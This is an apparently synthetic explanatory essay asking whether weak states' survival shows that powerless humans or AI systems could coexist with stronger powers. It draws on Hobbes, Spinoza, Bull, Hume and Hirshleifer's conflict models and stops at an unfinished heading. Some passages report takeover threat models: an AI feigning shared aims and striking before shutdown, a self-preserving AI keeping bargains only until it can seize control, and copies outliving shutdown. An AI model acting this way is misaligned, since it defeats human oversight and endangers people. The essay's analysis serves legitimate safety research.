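# Does the survival of weak states show that powerless people or AI systems could survive too?

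## What the survival of weak states is taken to show

A weak state has far less military and economic power than the states that could attack it, though it may be rich and well governed. Many exist, and some have survived for generations beside much stronger neighbours with no world government to protect them. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat this as evidence that people might also live safely alongside AI systems far stronger than themselves. The same reasoning might apply to citizens under very powerful rulers, or to AI systems living among states.

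Estonia, for example, has about 1.4 million inhabitants and borders Russia, which has roughly a hundred times as many people and a vast nuclear arsenal. Estonia nevertheless runs its own parliament, courts and army, and it has helped shape the European Union's law on AI. However, Holger Mölder, a scholar at Tallinn University of Technology, argues in Trialoog's *AI at the gates* that power-based agreements between major states are displacing a rules-based order, which leaves small states less freedom to act.

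The powerless person in this comparison has a government that needs neither workers nor soldiers. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* uses the term "labour-replacing AI" for systems that do most paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, so that human labour loses nearly all its market value. A government with such systems could support itself with machines and use them for policing too. Empires have often recruited enforcers from a different ethnic group than the people they police, because the two groups already resent each other. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that autonomous weapons would offer the same advantage at scale, along with secret police who are hard to bribe. Disempowered citizens are people whose rulers no longer need their labour, taxes, military service or consent.

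A powerless person could not defeat the government, just as Estonia alone could not defeat Russia. How much we can infer about that person's chances from Estonia's survival depends on why Estonia has survived.

### Rough equality and anarchy

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic reason for thinking that differences in power between individual people matter less than they seem to. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he claimed that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by stealth ("secret machination"), since even the strongest man has to sleep, or by confederacy with others who face the same danger. Hobbes was claiming only rough equality, in which some people are stronger or quicker than others but nobody is far enough ahead to be safe. He thought people differ even less in mental ability, because prudence comes from experience, which everyone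 gains with time.

Hobbes argued that this equality leads to conflict. People of similar ability have similar hopes, so two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies. Each then distrusts the other, and because waiting is dangerous, it is reasonable to strike first and keep subduing others until no one left is a threat. Some people also fight for gain or reputation. Without a common power over them all, the result is a war of everyone against everyone. Hobbes used "war" to mean a lasting readiness to fight, even when no one is fighting.

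Shared vulnerability also helps people escape conflict, because it gives even the strong a reason to accept a common authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* reads Hobbes as assuming that no one is invulnerable or can expect to dominate the rest. Someone whom nobody could kill would have much less reason to accept a common authority, so rough equality matters for order as well as for the outcome of fights.

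The philosopher John Rawls similarly argued that certain facts about human life, including rough equality of power, explain why self-interested people would accept shared rules of justice at all. *Artificial Persons* (2026) traces that equality to the body. People are always vulnerable, die, stay recognisably the same person over time, and cannot be in two places at once. At least the last of these limits does not apply to software that runs in many copies.

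Anarchy is the absence of a common government over the parties. It need not mean disorder, since countries trade and sign treaties under anarchy every day. Hobbes thought kings lived in it permanently, "in the state and posture of Gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Yet he added that this does not produce the misery that anarchy brings to individuals, because rulers who stand guard in this way protect the industry of their subjects. So Hobbes saw that states can do without a common government better than people can, a difference that Baruch Spinoza and later Hedley Bull developed. But his reason concerns the welfare of subjects, and does not show that a weaker king will keep his throne.

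### The inference, step by step

Set out in full, the argument from weak states runs as follows.

1. States live without a common government over them.
2. They are very unequal in power.
3. Most of the weak ones survive.
4. So survival without a common government does not require rough equality.
5. So people, or AI systems, much weaker than those around them can expect to survive as well.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. Step 3 depends on the period, since counts of state deaths are much lower after 1945 than before. Step 4 follows if the first three hold, but it shows only that something other than rough equality can keep weak states alive.

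Step 5, the one under test, needs the further premise that whatever protects weak states is also available to a weak person or AI system. It also moves from what can happen to what one should expect. A few dozen surviving microstates would be enough to show that rough equality is not necessary for survival, but a disempowered citizen could infer very little from them about the odds of surviving.

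### Three relationships that people run together

Writers apply step 5 to at least three situations, and evidence about one of them often has no bearing on the others.

The first case is citizens under rulers equipped with AI. Both sides are human and share a government, but that government is the stronger party, so no authority stands above both. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, argues that automation will make seizing power easier and more rewarding, and that citizens who wait too long may have no power left to undo the seizure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should control the government, but that as it becomes clearer who stands to gain, those people will work harder to keep their gains.

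Humanity facing stronger AI is different, because governments and armies would also be on the weak side. No human great power could protect the rest, and any rivalry that helped people would have to be among AI systems.

An AI actor, meaning an AI system or group of systems that pursues goals on its own behalf and is not a state, may instead be weaker than the states around it. *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes AIs without legal freedoms as being at the mercy of whoever controls them. Such an AI has a motive to pretend that it shares its controllers' aims, and perhaps to attack before they shut it down. This resembles the distrust Hobbes described between equals, except that the AI is much weaker and may be hiding its intentions.

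Even if an AI would avoid war because it would lose more than it gained, that would not protect people from their own president if the president commanded a machine police force.

### Seven protections of a weak state

Seven things can keep a weak state alive. Most weak states have several at once, so it is hard to tell which one explains their survival.

- Defence cost is what an attacker must spend to defeat the weaker party. Finland lost territory to the Soviet Union in the winter of 1939–40, but it inflicted heavy losses and kept its independence.
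- Holding cost is what a conqueror must spend to rule and extract value after winning. Soviet troops took Kabul within days in 1979 and left Afghanistan nine years later without having secured it.
- Outside balance is protection that comes from allies or from rivalry among the strong. Siam, now Thailand, escaped colonisation partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer between their empires.
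- Usefulness is protection that comes from supplying something the stronger party wants and cannot simply take. A small country whose engineers make advanced chips has this, because an invasion could ruin the factories and scatter the engineers.
- Self-sufficiency is the ability to live on one's own resources if the stronger party stops dealing with one. Japan managed for two centuries with very little foreign trade, though that did not help when American warships arrived in 1853.
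- Recognition is protection that comes from a legal status others accept. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations Security Council declared the annexation void.
- Recovery is the ability to return after defeat. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940, and Estonia regained its independence in 1991.

### Who expects coexistence, and who denies it

The fullest version of the inference among writers on AI came up in an argument about trade. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) attacked the idea that people could keep themselves safe by trading with much smarter machines. That idea relies on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's result that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make thirty hot dogs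 and thirty buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps thirty of them for fifteen of Sylvania's hot dogs, the same meals take Freedonia 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but objects that it only compares trade with no trade. It assumes that both parties survive and leaves out the option of one taking what the other has. Horses went to glue factories once cars arrived, and the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

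In a reply posted under the essay, a commenter wrote that countries trade across vast differences in military power, and that some have almost no army, yet neither their neighbours nor the United States invade them. The commenter's explanation was that war is usually more expensive than compromise, even for the strong, and not that strong countries are kind. This is very nearly the argument in steps 1 to 5, with an added explanation of why the strong hold back. The commenter also made the argument conditional on AIs emerging inside an existing system of law and, unlike animals, being able to make contracts.

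Another participant thought wars between nation-states tell us little about the question, because Yudkowsky expects AI to develop technology that makes killing people take fewer resources than trading with them. The first commenter conceded that if killing took no resources, an AI would do it for any benefit, however small, but doubted that the amount needed would be "literally zero". Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard it would be for an AI to overcome people's defences. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly argues that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that a takeover would be very easy, and that an AI's choice becomes much more complicated without it.

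*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* offers another reason why nations are a poor guide to whether powerless people could survive. Most of the value of a conquered country lies in its people and infrastructure, which take time to rebuild and bring under control, and few nations are better than their neighbours at everything. An AI that could build its own factories and workers would lose far less by getting rid of the existing ones.

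Guive Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, expects coexistence to rest on a shared interest in secure property rather than on force. Alaska holds roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win the civil war that followed. He thinks they hold back mainly because expropriation on that scale would destroy trust in property everywhere. AIs that owned property would have a similar reason to hold back, since each would worry that it might be next. He argues that this would protect humans even when their labour is worthless, provided there are many AIs and they cannot coordinate perfectly.

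The example is awkward support for step 5 because Alaska is not in anarchy. It has senators, federal courts and residents who can move to other states, so it is better evidence about recognition inside a federation than about a weak party on its own. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, directly disputes the extension to AI. It argues that AIs might need rules among themselves but leave humans out of them, and that a single AI might come to dominate and need no such rules.

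*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) offers qualified optimism. It assumes an AI that is stronger than people, grasping and indifferent to human aims, and argues that such an AI, if patient enough, would still take only part of what humans make because it has a stake in their future output. This protection depends on humans being useful, so it ends if they make nothing the AI wants. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) is more pessimistic about lasting partnership. It distinguishes three hopes: that AI will keep needing people, that it will stay under their control, and that it will care about them. Only the first has much of a parallel among weak states; Estonia, for example, does not control Russia or count on Russia to care about it.

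The comparison with states can also serve as a warning. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) liken humans and misaligned AIs to nations with incompatible goals. Their models suggest that under present law each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, however damaging the conflict. They expect coexistence to be more likely if AIs gain the rights to make contracts and hold property.

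Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the broadest denial in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that deals between human groups tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and that strong imbalances "have generally turned out badly for the underdog." Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep a stable peace because an attack could destroy the attacker too, but that reason for peace disappears if one finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty. By the same reasoning, a bargain with a self-preserving AI would probably last only until the AI could take over.

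They offer no count to support that sentence, and their cases come largely from ecology, such as invasive species that crowd out native ones. Species, unlike states, cannot form alliances or threaten sanctions. But the commenter who pointed to countries without armies offered no count either, and both sides can find cases that support them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) uses the British colonisation of Australia, where settlers seized land and treated Aboriginal institutions as negligible. Assadi concedes that Tasmania is the most plausible case of profitable total expropriation. He thinks AI would resemble it only if a sharply separate and very powerful society of AIs met humanity suddenly, instead of developing within the existing economy.

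Weak states may not stay safe themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the United States and China agreeing, before either has superintelligence, to respect each other's sovereignty and share the gains. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but once one of them has gained superintelligence first, it no longer has a reason to sign. The research group Forethought sees the same problem for middle powers that supply chips to the United States in return for access to its best AI, because the United States might stop needing the chips once it has superintelligence. As one remedy, Forethought suggests giving those allies kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the machines if the United States cut them off.

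## How philosophers have told states apart from persons

Step 5 of the argument from weak states reasons from states to people and AI systems, but philosophers have more often reasoned from people to states. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, called their argument the domestic analogy. *Reflections on the Domestic Analogy* quotes his definition of it as the argument that because individuals need a common power over them to live in peace, states must need one too. Critics replied that states are very unlike human beings, so they can manage without a world government. This reply is also a problem for step 5, because if states manage thanks to features that no person has, their success is little evidence that a powerless person could survive.

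### Hobbes's sovereigns and Spinoza's exception

According to *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, Hobbes applied the analogy between states and persons to the problem of living without a common power but not to the solution, and he never proposed a ruler over kings. This is probably because, as he remarked, kings on guard protect their subjects' industry. In *Leviathan*, people without a government do not farm, build or sail, because no one can count on keeping the results. A king's troops alarm his neighbours but allow his subjects to farm, whereas a lone person has nobody to plant for him while he stands guard.

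Hobbes's remark is rather optimistic about war. Armies trample crops, and he published it three years after the end of the Thirty Years' War, which had emptied large parts of Germany. The remark also does not imply that subjects will keep the same ruler. In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, Bull (1981) points out that Hobbes lets a subject submit to a foreign conqueror once his life is in the conqueror's hands, and gives him no good reason to prefer his own king. In a later dialogue, Hobbes had a student ask why conquest would make people worse off if their own king could already take whatever he pleased. The philosopher answers that under William the Conqueror it was a disgrace to be English. Bull thinks this is a good answer, but that Hobbes could not have drawn it from *Leviathan*, where a state may fall and its subjects carry on under the victor.

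In *Political Treatise*, unfinished at his death in 1677, Spinoza explained why a state is safer than a person. He held that everyone has exactly as much natural right as power. Two states are therefore related as two people are in the state of nature, except that a state can guard against being overpowered, while a person cannot because he sleeps every day, is often ill or grieving, and eventually grows old. Spinoza thought it futile for one person to try to protect himself against everyone else, and said that the natural right of someone in that position exists more in opinion than in fact.

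Hobbes had used the same human frailty to show that the weak have a chance against the strong. Together, the two arguments complicate any lesson drawn from small states, because organisation makes strong states harder to kill as well as weak ones. Sentries who take turns sleeping protect a small commonwealth from a large one, but the large one has sentries too, so the small one loses its chance of catching its enemy off guard.

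Spinoza did not think that every commonwealth succeeds in guarding itself. He held that a commonwealth falls under another's control if it fears the other's power, if the other can stop it from doing what it wants, or if it needs the other's help to survive or grow. By that standard, many weak states would be under another's control, including some that live comfortably under an ally's protection. He also thought that a treaty lasts only as long as the hope or fear that produced it, and that a state that trusts its ally for longer can blame only its own foolishness.

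### Bull's third objection to the domestic analogy

Bull criticized the analogy most fully in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), where he made three objections. The first is that relations between states do not look much like Hobbes's natural condition, since trade and industry go on. The second is that even individuals keep rules for reasons other than fear of a government, such as habit and mutual interest. The third is that states are very unlike individuals.

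He first argues that people organised as a state can provide a defence that doesn't depend on the frailties of any one of them. If a general falls ill, for example, a deputy can take over. Second, one act can kill a person, and nobody can undo it, whereas war, as the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz observed, is always a series of blows rather than a single instantaneous one, and each blow gives both sides time to reconsider. Third, defeat in war has only occasionally meant the physical extinction of the defeated people. Clausewitz thought that defeat might be only a passing evil, and some annexed states, such as Estonia, have returned. *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought* (Jaede, 2015) finds a related idea in Hobbes: because commonwealths are artificial, people can take them apart and reassemble them to restore peace after an invasion.

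States may also find it easier to cooperate than people do, because a single blow rarely destroys a state. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, doubts that people in Hobbes's natural condition could learn to trust each other through repeated dealings, each returning good for good and harm for harm. Such trust has to begin with low-risk encounters, and a person who misjudges a stranger in the natural condition may not live to meet him again. A state that loses a border province to a treacherous neighbour usually survives to retaliate, and the neighbour knows this before it attacks.

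Bull adds that states, unlike Hobbes's individuals, are unequally vulnerable. Hoekstra explains that in Hobbes's account, differences in strength between individuals never settle into a stable hierarchy, partly because a person who is weaker in one respect may be stronger in another, and hardly anyone accepts that he is inferior. A stable hierarchy can form among states, and great powers have less to fear from small powers than small powers have from them. Bull contrasts Canada, which people between the world wars likened to a fireproof house, with Belgium and Holland in the front line. He regards this inequality as a basic condition of the order that states have built. Jaede, by contrast, reads Hobbes as suggesting that an artificial equality of power could keep relations between states largely peaceful, even though natural equality has the opposite effect on individuals.

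Bull argues that inequality steadies the system by making great powers more secure, but this does little to protect weak states such as Belgium. In 1772, for example, Russia, Prussia and Austria eased the tensions among themselves by each taking a piece of Poland. Bull's aim was to show that a society of states can exist without a government over it, and his argument does that well. Only the points about defence, slow wars and survivable defeat bear on whether the weakest members of that society are safe.

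Those points also depend on the weapons of the day, as Bull recognised. In *The Anarchical Society* he asks whether nuclear weapons have made possible a war that consists of a single blow with final results, and whether their spread to small states might one day let the weakest kill the strongest. Four years later he observed that the spread of nuclear weapons had so far neither removed the inequalities between states nor pushed them towards a world government. Many people had come to see the new vulnerability as a guarantee of peace. Fear of death drives Hobbes's individuals to accept a ruler, but it had kept the nuclear powers armed and facing each other like gladiators.

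Bengio and colleagues warn that one side could gain a near-certain means of destroying the other. If that happened, the rival would be as mortal as a person. It could no longer rely on Spinoza's sentries, or on war being a succession of blows, as Clausewitz described it.

### What a person does not inherit from a state

The advantages that Spinoza and Bull describe all come from the fact that a state consists of many people. An army, for example, can survive the deaths of individual soldiers by replacing them. It is therefore a mistake to infer from a state's resilience that any one of its citizens is resilient too.

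A state can also survive while many of its people die. Under the Khmer Rouge, between 1975 and 1979, Cambodia lost 1.5 to 2 million of its roughly 8 million inhabitants, mostly through its own government's actions and policies. It remained a state throughout and kept its seat at the United Nations. East Germany ceased to exist in October 1990, and its 16 million people became citizens of a larger Germany. A count of surviving states would include Cambodia but not East Germany, so using such a count to estimate people's prospects requires checking what happened to the people in each state.

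Spinoza went further and thought that the state's strength comes partly at the citizen's expense. He wrote that the more the commonwealth exceeds a citizen in power, the less right that citizen has. The army that keeps out foreigners can also put down a riot. On his account, a government is restrained because measures that most people resent give them a reason to unite against it, which reduces its power.

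That restraint protects people who are able to organise. An organised citizenry can acquire some of the features that Bull found in states, such as members who take turns and leaders whom it can replace. But citizens have to build such an organisation themselves, even if they live in a resilient state. A government with automated police might well be able to stop them while they are still a few people meeting in a kitchen.

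### Beitz's four conditions

The American political philosopher Charles Beitz examined the comparison from another side in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He was answering sceptics who held that states have no moral obligations to one another because they live in Hobbes's natural condition. Beitz asked what would have to be true for Hobbes's prediction of general war to apply to states, and found four conditions:

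1. States are the actors in international relations.
2. They are relatively equal in power, so that the weakest can defeat the strongest.
3. Each can run its internal affairs independently of the internal policies of the others.
4. Without a superior power to enforce rules, no state can rely on the others to keep them.

He argued that the world of his day met none of them. Multinational companies put pressure on governments, and so do officials who deal directly with their counterparts abroad. Regional organisations have helped settle disputes peacefully. Employment and prices in one country depend on what other governments do, so an attack can wreck arrangements that the attacker also relies on. There is no world police force, but states can censure, embargo or exclude a country that breaks the rules. They mostly keep agreements on matters such as post and health because none of them benefits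 unless the others cooperate.

States most plainly fail the condition of equal power. The philosopher David Gauthier had suggested that nuclear weapons bring states closer to Hobbes's equality. Beitz replied that most states would never have these weapons, that the states with them differ in their ability to retaliate, and that conventional forces still separate strong from weak as long as deterrence works. The most one could say was that no state can dominate all the others. This is a much weaker condition than rough equality, because a state that cannot dominate all the others may still dominate its neighbours.

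Some of Beitz's evidence for cooperation is less reassuring than he suggests. He lists the Warsaw Pact among the associations in which states voluntarily follow common rules, but Soviet and other Warsaw Pact troops had invaded Czechoslovakia, a member, in 1968. Beitz placed international relations between Hobbes's state of nature and domestic society, with shared interests but weak institutions for acting on them, and he did not claim that war was over.

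If he was broadly right, weak states have survived in conditions milder than Hobbes's anarchy. Step 1 of the argument is still true, since there is no common government, but the weak states in step 3 benefit from go-betweens, mutual dependence and habits of compliance that the word "anarchy" doesn't convey. Disempowered citizens might not have these. Courts, churches and companies could still act as go-betweens if the rulers allowed it. But a government that relies on machines instead of its citizens meets a one-sided version of Beitz's third condition, because it can run its affairs without caring how its citizens fare. Those citizens would face an inequality at least as great as that between states, but without the interdependence that makes inequality between states bearable.

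### Hume's creatures without resentment

David Hume considered a case in which the weak have nothing to bargain with. In section 3 of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argued that justice, by which he meant chiefly the rules of property, exists only because it is useful to people in certain circumstances. To test this, he imagined a species of rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He concluded that we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently but no duties of justice toward them, and that they would own nothing except by our permission.

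Hume's creatures cannot resist at all, and very few weak states are that powerless. Finland could not defeat the Soviet Union in 1940, but it made the Soviets feel its resentment. So the strong usually have something to gain from keeping rules with weak states, and the survival of those states is no evidence about what happens to those who cannot resist. A single person facing an automated government may well be unable to resist, and being rational would not help, since Hume's creatures are rational too.

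In the next section of the *Enquiry*, Hume compared nations with individuals. He wrote that people cannot live without associating with others, whereas nations can get by without dealings with one another, and to some extent even through a general war. He concluded that justice binds nations less strictly than it binds persons. For the weaker party, the difference is one of self-sufficiency, since a state that others shun still has its own farmers and doctors, while a person whom everyone shuns has neither.

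Hume also thought that the strong overestimate their superiority. He wrote that Europeans' advantages over the American Indians had tempted them to imagine that they stood in this relation and to abandon all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His other example was women, whom many nations barred from owning property. He said men acting together had enough force to maintain this tyranny, but women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion. The passage is condescending, but it identifies a real protection. The strong were divided, and each of them lived with someone from the weaker side. Machines that enforced a ruler's orders would have no family ties to the people they controlled.

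Many philosophers reject Hume's conclusion about what the strong owe the weak. Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that people with severe disabilities have claims of justice whatever their bargaining power. She may be right. A ruler who mistreated defenceless people would then be acting unjustly, but that would not give the ruler a selfish reason to stop.

### Equality as something to acknowledge

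Another response is that human equality never depended on strength. Risse (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, describes a reading of Hobbes in which people are not equal, but natural law requires them to recognise each other as equals because they would otherwise argue endlessly about who is superior. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes called the breach of this rule pride. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he argues that if nature has made people equal, they should acknowledge it, and if it has not, they should still admit equality, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms.

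On this reading, a person can count as the strongest man's equal without being able to kill him. But the reason Hobbes gives for the rule is peace, which matters to those who would suffer without it. A ruler who insulted Hume's creatures by refusing them equal terms would suffer nothing, because they could not start a war over it.

Relations between states suggest that the rule can still protect parties whom nobody fears. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a small republic is as much a sovereign state as the most powerful kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, and so does China. China has no reason to fear Tuvalu, but it has reasons to want other large states to respect sovereignty, and a rule that exempted small countries would start quarrels about which countries were small.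 A convention that the strong keep mainly for each other's sake can therefore protect a weak party, provided that they count it as a member. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* disputes that AIs would count humans as members.

### Persons without a single body

All these arguments take for granted that a person has one body. Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar drop that assumption in *Artificial Persons*, published in July 2026. They use Rawls's standard, on which a person is a being with the capacity to have a sense of justice and to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They do not think present AI systems meet it, and they expect that any system that did would result from deliberate design. An artificial person could split into many identical copies, merge them again, restore itself from a backup and go on indefinitely. It could still be harmed, though by different means than we can,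 and the available computing power would limit its numbers. They consider it an open question whether it would be roughly our equal in power.

Under Spinoza's exception, a being like this would belong with states rather than persons. It would not grow old, one copy could keep watch while another worked, and destroying one copy would not necessarily destroy the being. The example of weak states is therefore more relevant to an AI weaker than the states around it than to a lone human being, at least if the AI can keep its copies running on machines that others may own. The same features would put people facing a stronger AI at a disadvantage, because Hobbes's weakest man could hope to kill the strongest in his sleep, whereas destroying one copy of a program would achieve very little.

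Howells-Whitaker and Lazar worry more about whether artificial persons would need us. Rawls thought that people accept principles of justice partly because they depend on one another for scarce goods. Artificial persons would need electricity and computing power instead of food and shelter. Producing these uses resources that people also need, but this may not make the two sides depend on each other. *Artificial Persons* cites Aristotle's observation that gods do not need to live in the city. Even if artificial persons joined our society, it is unclear how many votes a citizen who can copy itself should have.

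They suggest that humans and artificial persons might live as two groups under something like Rawls's "law of peoples", his principles for relations between whole societies. Humanity would then deal with artificial persons much as one country deals with another. It could organise a common defence and make treaties, as Estonia does, but only as a group. A human living alone among the artificial persons would be more like a traveller in a country where their own has no embassy.

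## Models and laboratory tests of conflict between unequal rivals

Spinoza and Bull explain why a state is harder to kill than a person, but not how much a weak party can expect to keep when a stronger one wants what it has. Economists have built models to calculate this, and some have tested them in laboratory experiments with paid students.

The models assume that people can make a living in two ways, by producing things or by taking what others produce. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Jack Hirshleifer complained that economists had studied almost nothing but production and exchange. The word "war" does not appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, the standard textbook of its day.

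### The paradox of power

In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to stronger rivals because they have more reason to fight. A poor side gives up little output by fighting, and it may win part of what its rich rival produces.

In his model, each of two sides divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and fighting determines how they share it. If F1 and F2 are the amounts they spend on fighting, side 1's share of the pool is

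F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

The exponent m measures decisiveness, the degree to which greater effort produces victory. A side that puts in twice as much effort as its rival gets two thirds of the pool if m = 1, four fifths if m = 2, and sixteen seventeenths if m = 4. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, treats decisiveness as crucial to the outcome of strikes, lawsuits and crime as well as battles.

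Suppose side 1 has 80 units of resources and side 2 has 40, each unit put into production yields one unit of output, and m = 1.

1. The pool is whatever the two sides do not spend on fighting, which is 120 − F1 − F2. Side 1 gets F1/(F1 + F2) of it, and this simplifies to 120F1/(F1 + F2) − F1.
2. Side 1 does best to keep adding to its fighting until one more unit would gain it nothing. That happens when 120F2/(F1 + F2)² = 1.
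3. The same reasoning for side 2 gives 120F1/(F1 + F2)² = 1. Both equations can hold only if F1 = F2.
4. If each side spends F, then 120F/(2F)² = 1, so F = 30.

Side 1 therefore produces 50, side 2 produces 10, and each gets half of the 60. The richer side started with twice the resources but ends up with no more than the poorer side. Together they produce half of what they could have produced in peace. The poorer side spends three quarters of its resources on fighting, and the richer side spends three eighths.

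The two sides end up equal only if the poorer one has enough resources to match its rival's fighting. At m = 1, this means the richer side can have at most three times as much. Many weak states are outmatched by far more than that. With resources of 99 and 1, the weak side puts everything into fighting and produces nothing. The strong side's equation becomes 100/(F1 + 1)² = 1, so it puts 9 into fighting and produces 90. The weak side gets a tenth of that, which is 9, or nine times what it started with.

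At m = 2, the strong side chooses F1 to maximise (99 − F1) × F1²/(F1² + 1). This gives F1³ + 3F1 = 198, so F1 is about 5.7 and the weak side gets only about 2.8. At m = 4, the weak side gets 0.8, which is less than it started with. Its share of the pool is then below 1 per cent, so the paradox no longer holds.

| Decisiveness (m) | Strong side's fighting | Total output | Weak side gets | Strong side gets |
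|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 93.3 | 2.8 | 90.5 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 95.7 | 0.8 | 94.9 |

Greater decisiveness lets the strong side spend less on fighting a tiny rival and still keep more.

### Why the weak side does so well

The model divides the pool into shares, so neither side can eliminate the other in a single contest. One could instead treat each share as a probability of winning the whole pool. In his survey *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, Klaus Abbink notes that the predictions are the same either way if both sides care only about their average winnings. But a party that might die does not care only about averages. If shares are probabilities, the weak side in the 99-and-1 case has a one in ten chance of getting 90 and otherwise gets nothing. Even the side with 40 units would have a 50 per cent chance of winning each contest, and only about a 3 per cent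 chance of winning five in a row.

The weak side's success also gives the strong side a reason to kill it. The strong side ends up with 81 but would have 99 with no rival, so it would gain by spending anything up to 18 to get rid of a rival that owns 1. Both sides would do better under a deal that stopped the fighting and gave the weak side, say, 12, but the model leaves out both bargaining and extermination.

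The other assumption that protects the weak side is that everything produced can be contested. All of the 9 units it wins come from the strong side's output. If the strong side's output cannot be taken and the two fight only over what the weak side produces, then at m = 1 the weak side does best to spend about 0.28 on defence, and the strong side spends about 0.17 on attack. The weak side keeps about 0.45 of its original unit.

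Even with a common pool, the formula seems to overstate how well the very weak would do in a real conflict. If the strong side has 9,999 units instead of 99, a weak side with 1 unit ends up with 99. Christian Ewerhart, an economist at the University of Zurich, points out that the formula fits accounts of combat poorly. Those accounts suggest that each additional soldier should help an outnumbered army more than the last one did, until it overtakes the enemy. In 1989, Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, not their ratio. In a simple version, side 1's share is 1/(1 + e^(F2 − F1)). The weak side then survives but gains nothing, ending up with exactly 1 unit whether its rival has 99 or 9,999.

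The model can also represent how useful the weak side is to the strong one. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022), which restates the equations in computer code, uses a parameter s to measure how far the two sides' work is complementary, as when countries become closely linked by trade. At s = 1 their outputs add up, so 99 units of productive effort and 1 unit yield 100. At s = 2 they yield about 120, and a strong side that drove the weak one out of production would lose about 21. A worker whom machines can fully replace is close to the s = 1 case.

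States usually fit the assumption that one blow cannot eliminate them, for the reasons Bull gave. But not every weak state can threaten its rival's output. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, which led many large shipping companies to send their ships around Africa. Estonia has no comparable hold over Russia's economy, so the paradox of power does little to explain why Estonia survives.

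A single bullet can kill a person, but many people can obtain some of the output of the rich by striking, suing or voting. Hirshleifer used the paradox to explain why governments redistribute income from rich to poor. Disempowered citizens would have nothing to gain by striking. If their votes also stopped counting, the output of a guarded factory run by machines would be as far out of their reach as the strong side's output in the 0.45 example.

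One operator can shut down an AI system confined to a single data centre, but a system with copies in several countries might survive the loss of any one copy. An AI that writes a company's code and handles its payments could interfere with much of the company's output, at least until someone revokes its access. If the AI is the stronger party, it might guard its own factories and power stations well enough that people couldn't take them, while it could still take people's farmland.

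### When anarchy lasts

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asks how long such a contest can go on without someone taking charge. He regards anarchy as a fragile spontaneous order, not chaos. It may turn into a hierarchy, or into what he calls amorphy, where nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, as with fish in the open sea. He concludes that anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the level needed to survive.

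Decisiveness matters so much because each side fights the next round with the resources it won in the last. Suppose both sides always devote the same fraction of their resources to fighting, and the result determines how they split the resources for the next round. If m = 1/2, a four-to-one lead shrinks to two to one after one round and to about 1.4 to one after two. If m = 2, it grows to sixteen to one and then to 256 to one. The weaker side can slow this growth by devoting a larger fraction of its resources to fighting, but that fraction cannot exceed 100 percent.

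The weak side can fail the income condition even when it gains on its rival. Suppose it starts with 1 unit, can borrow enough to get through the fight, and must end up with 5 to survive. At m = 1 it ends up with 9 and survives. At m = 2 it starves with 2.8, even though that is nearly triple what it started with. Each contender also keeps less when there are more of them. At m = 1, two equal rivals each end up with half of what they started with, and ten each end up with a tenth.

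AI could raise or lower decisiveness. Ukraine had almost no navy left in 2022, but uncrewed boats and missiles helped it drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol, so cheap automated weapons can reduce the advantage of numbers. However, an AI that found the same flaw in all of a rival's computers might disable them within hours, bringing the rival closer to the near-certain defeat that Bengio and colleagues worry about. The effect may also differ between wars and domestic conflicts. A small country can buy drones, but a citizen under constant surveillance probably cannot, and police who can identify every organiser can arrest them before a crowd forms.

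AI's effect on incomes is also uncertain. Hirshleifer's condition concerns what each contender receives, so people whose labour has lost its market value might fall below the minimum even if AI makes the world so much richer that there is more than enough for everyone to live on. The number of contenders could also grow quickly if copies of AI systems came to pursue separate goals.

### Paying students to fight

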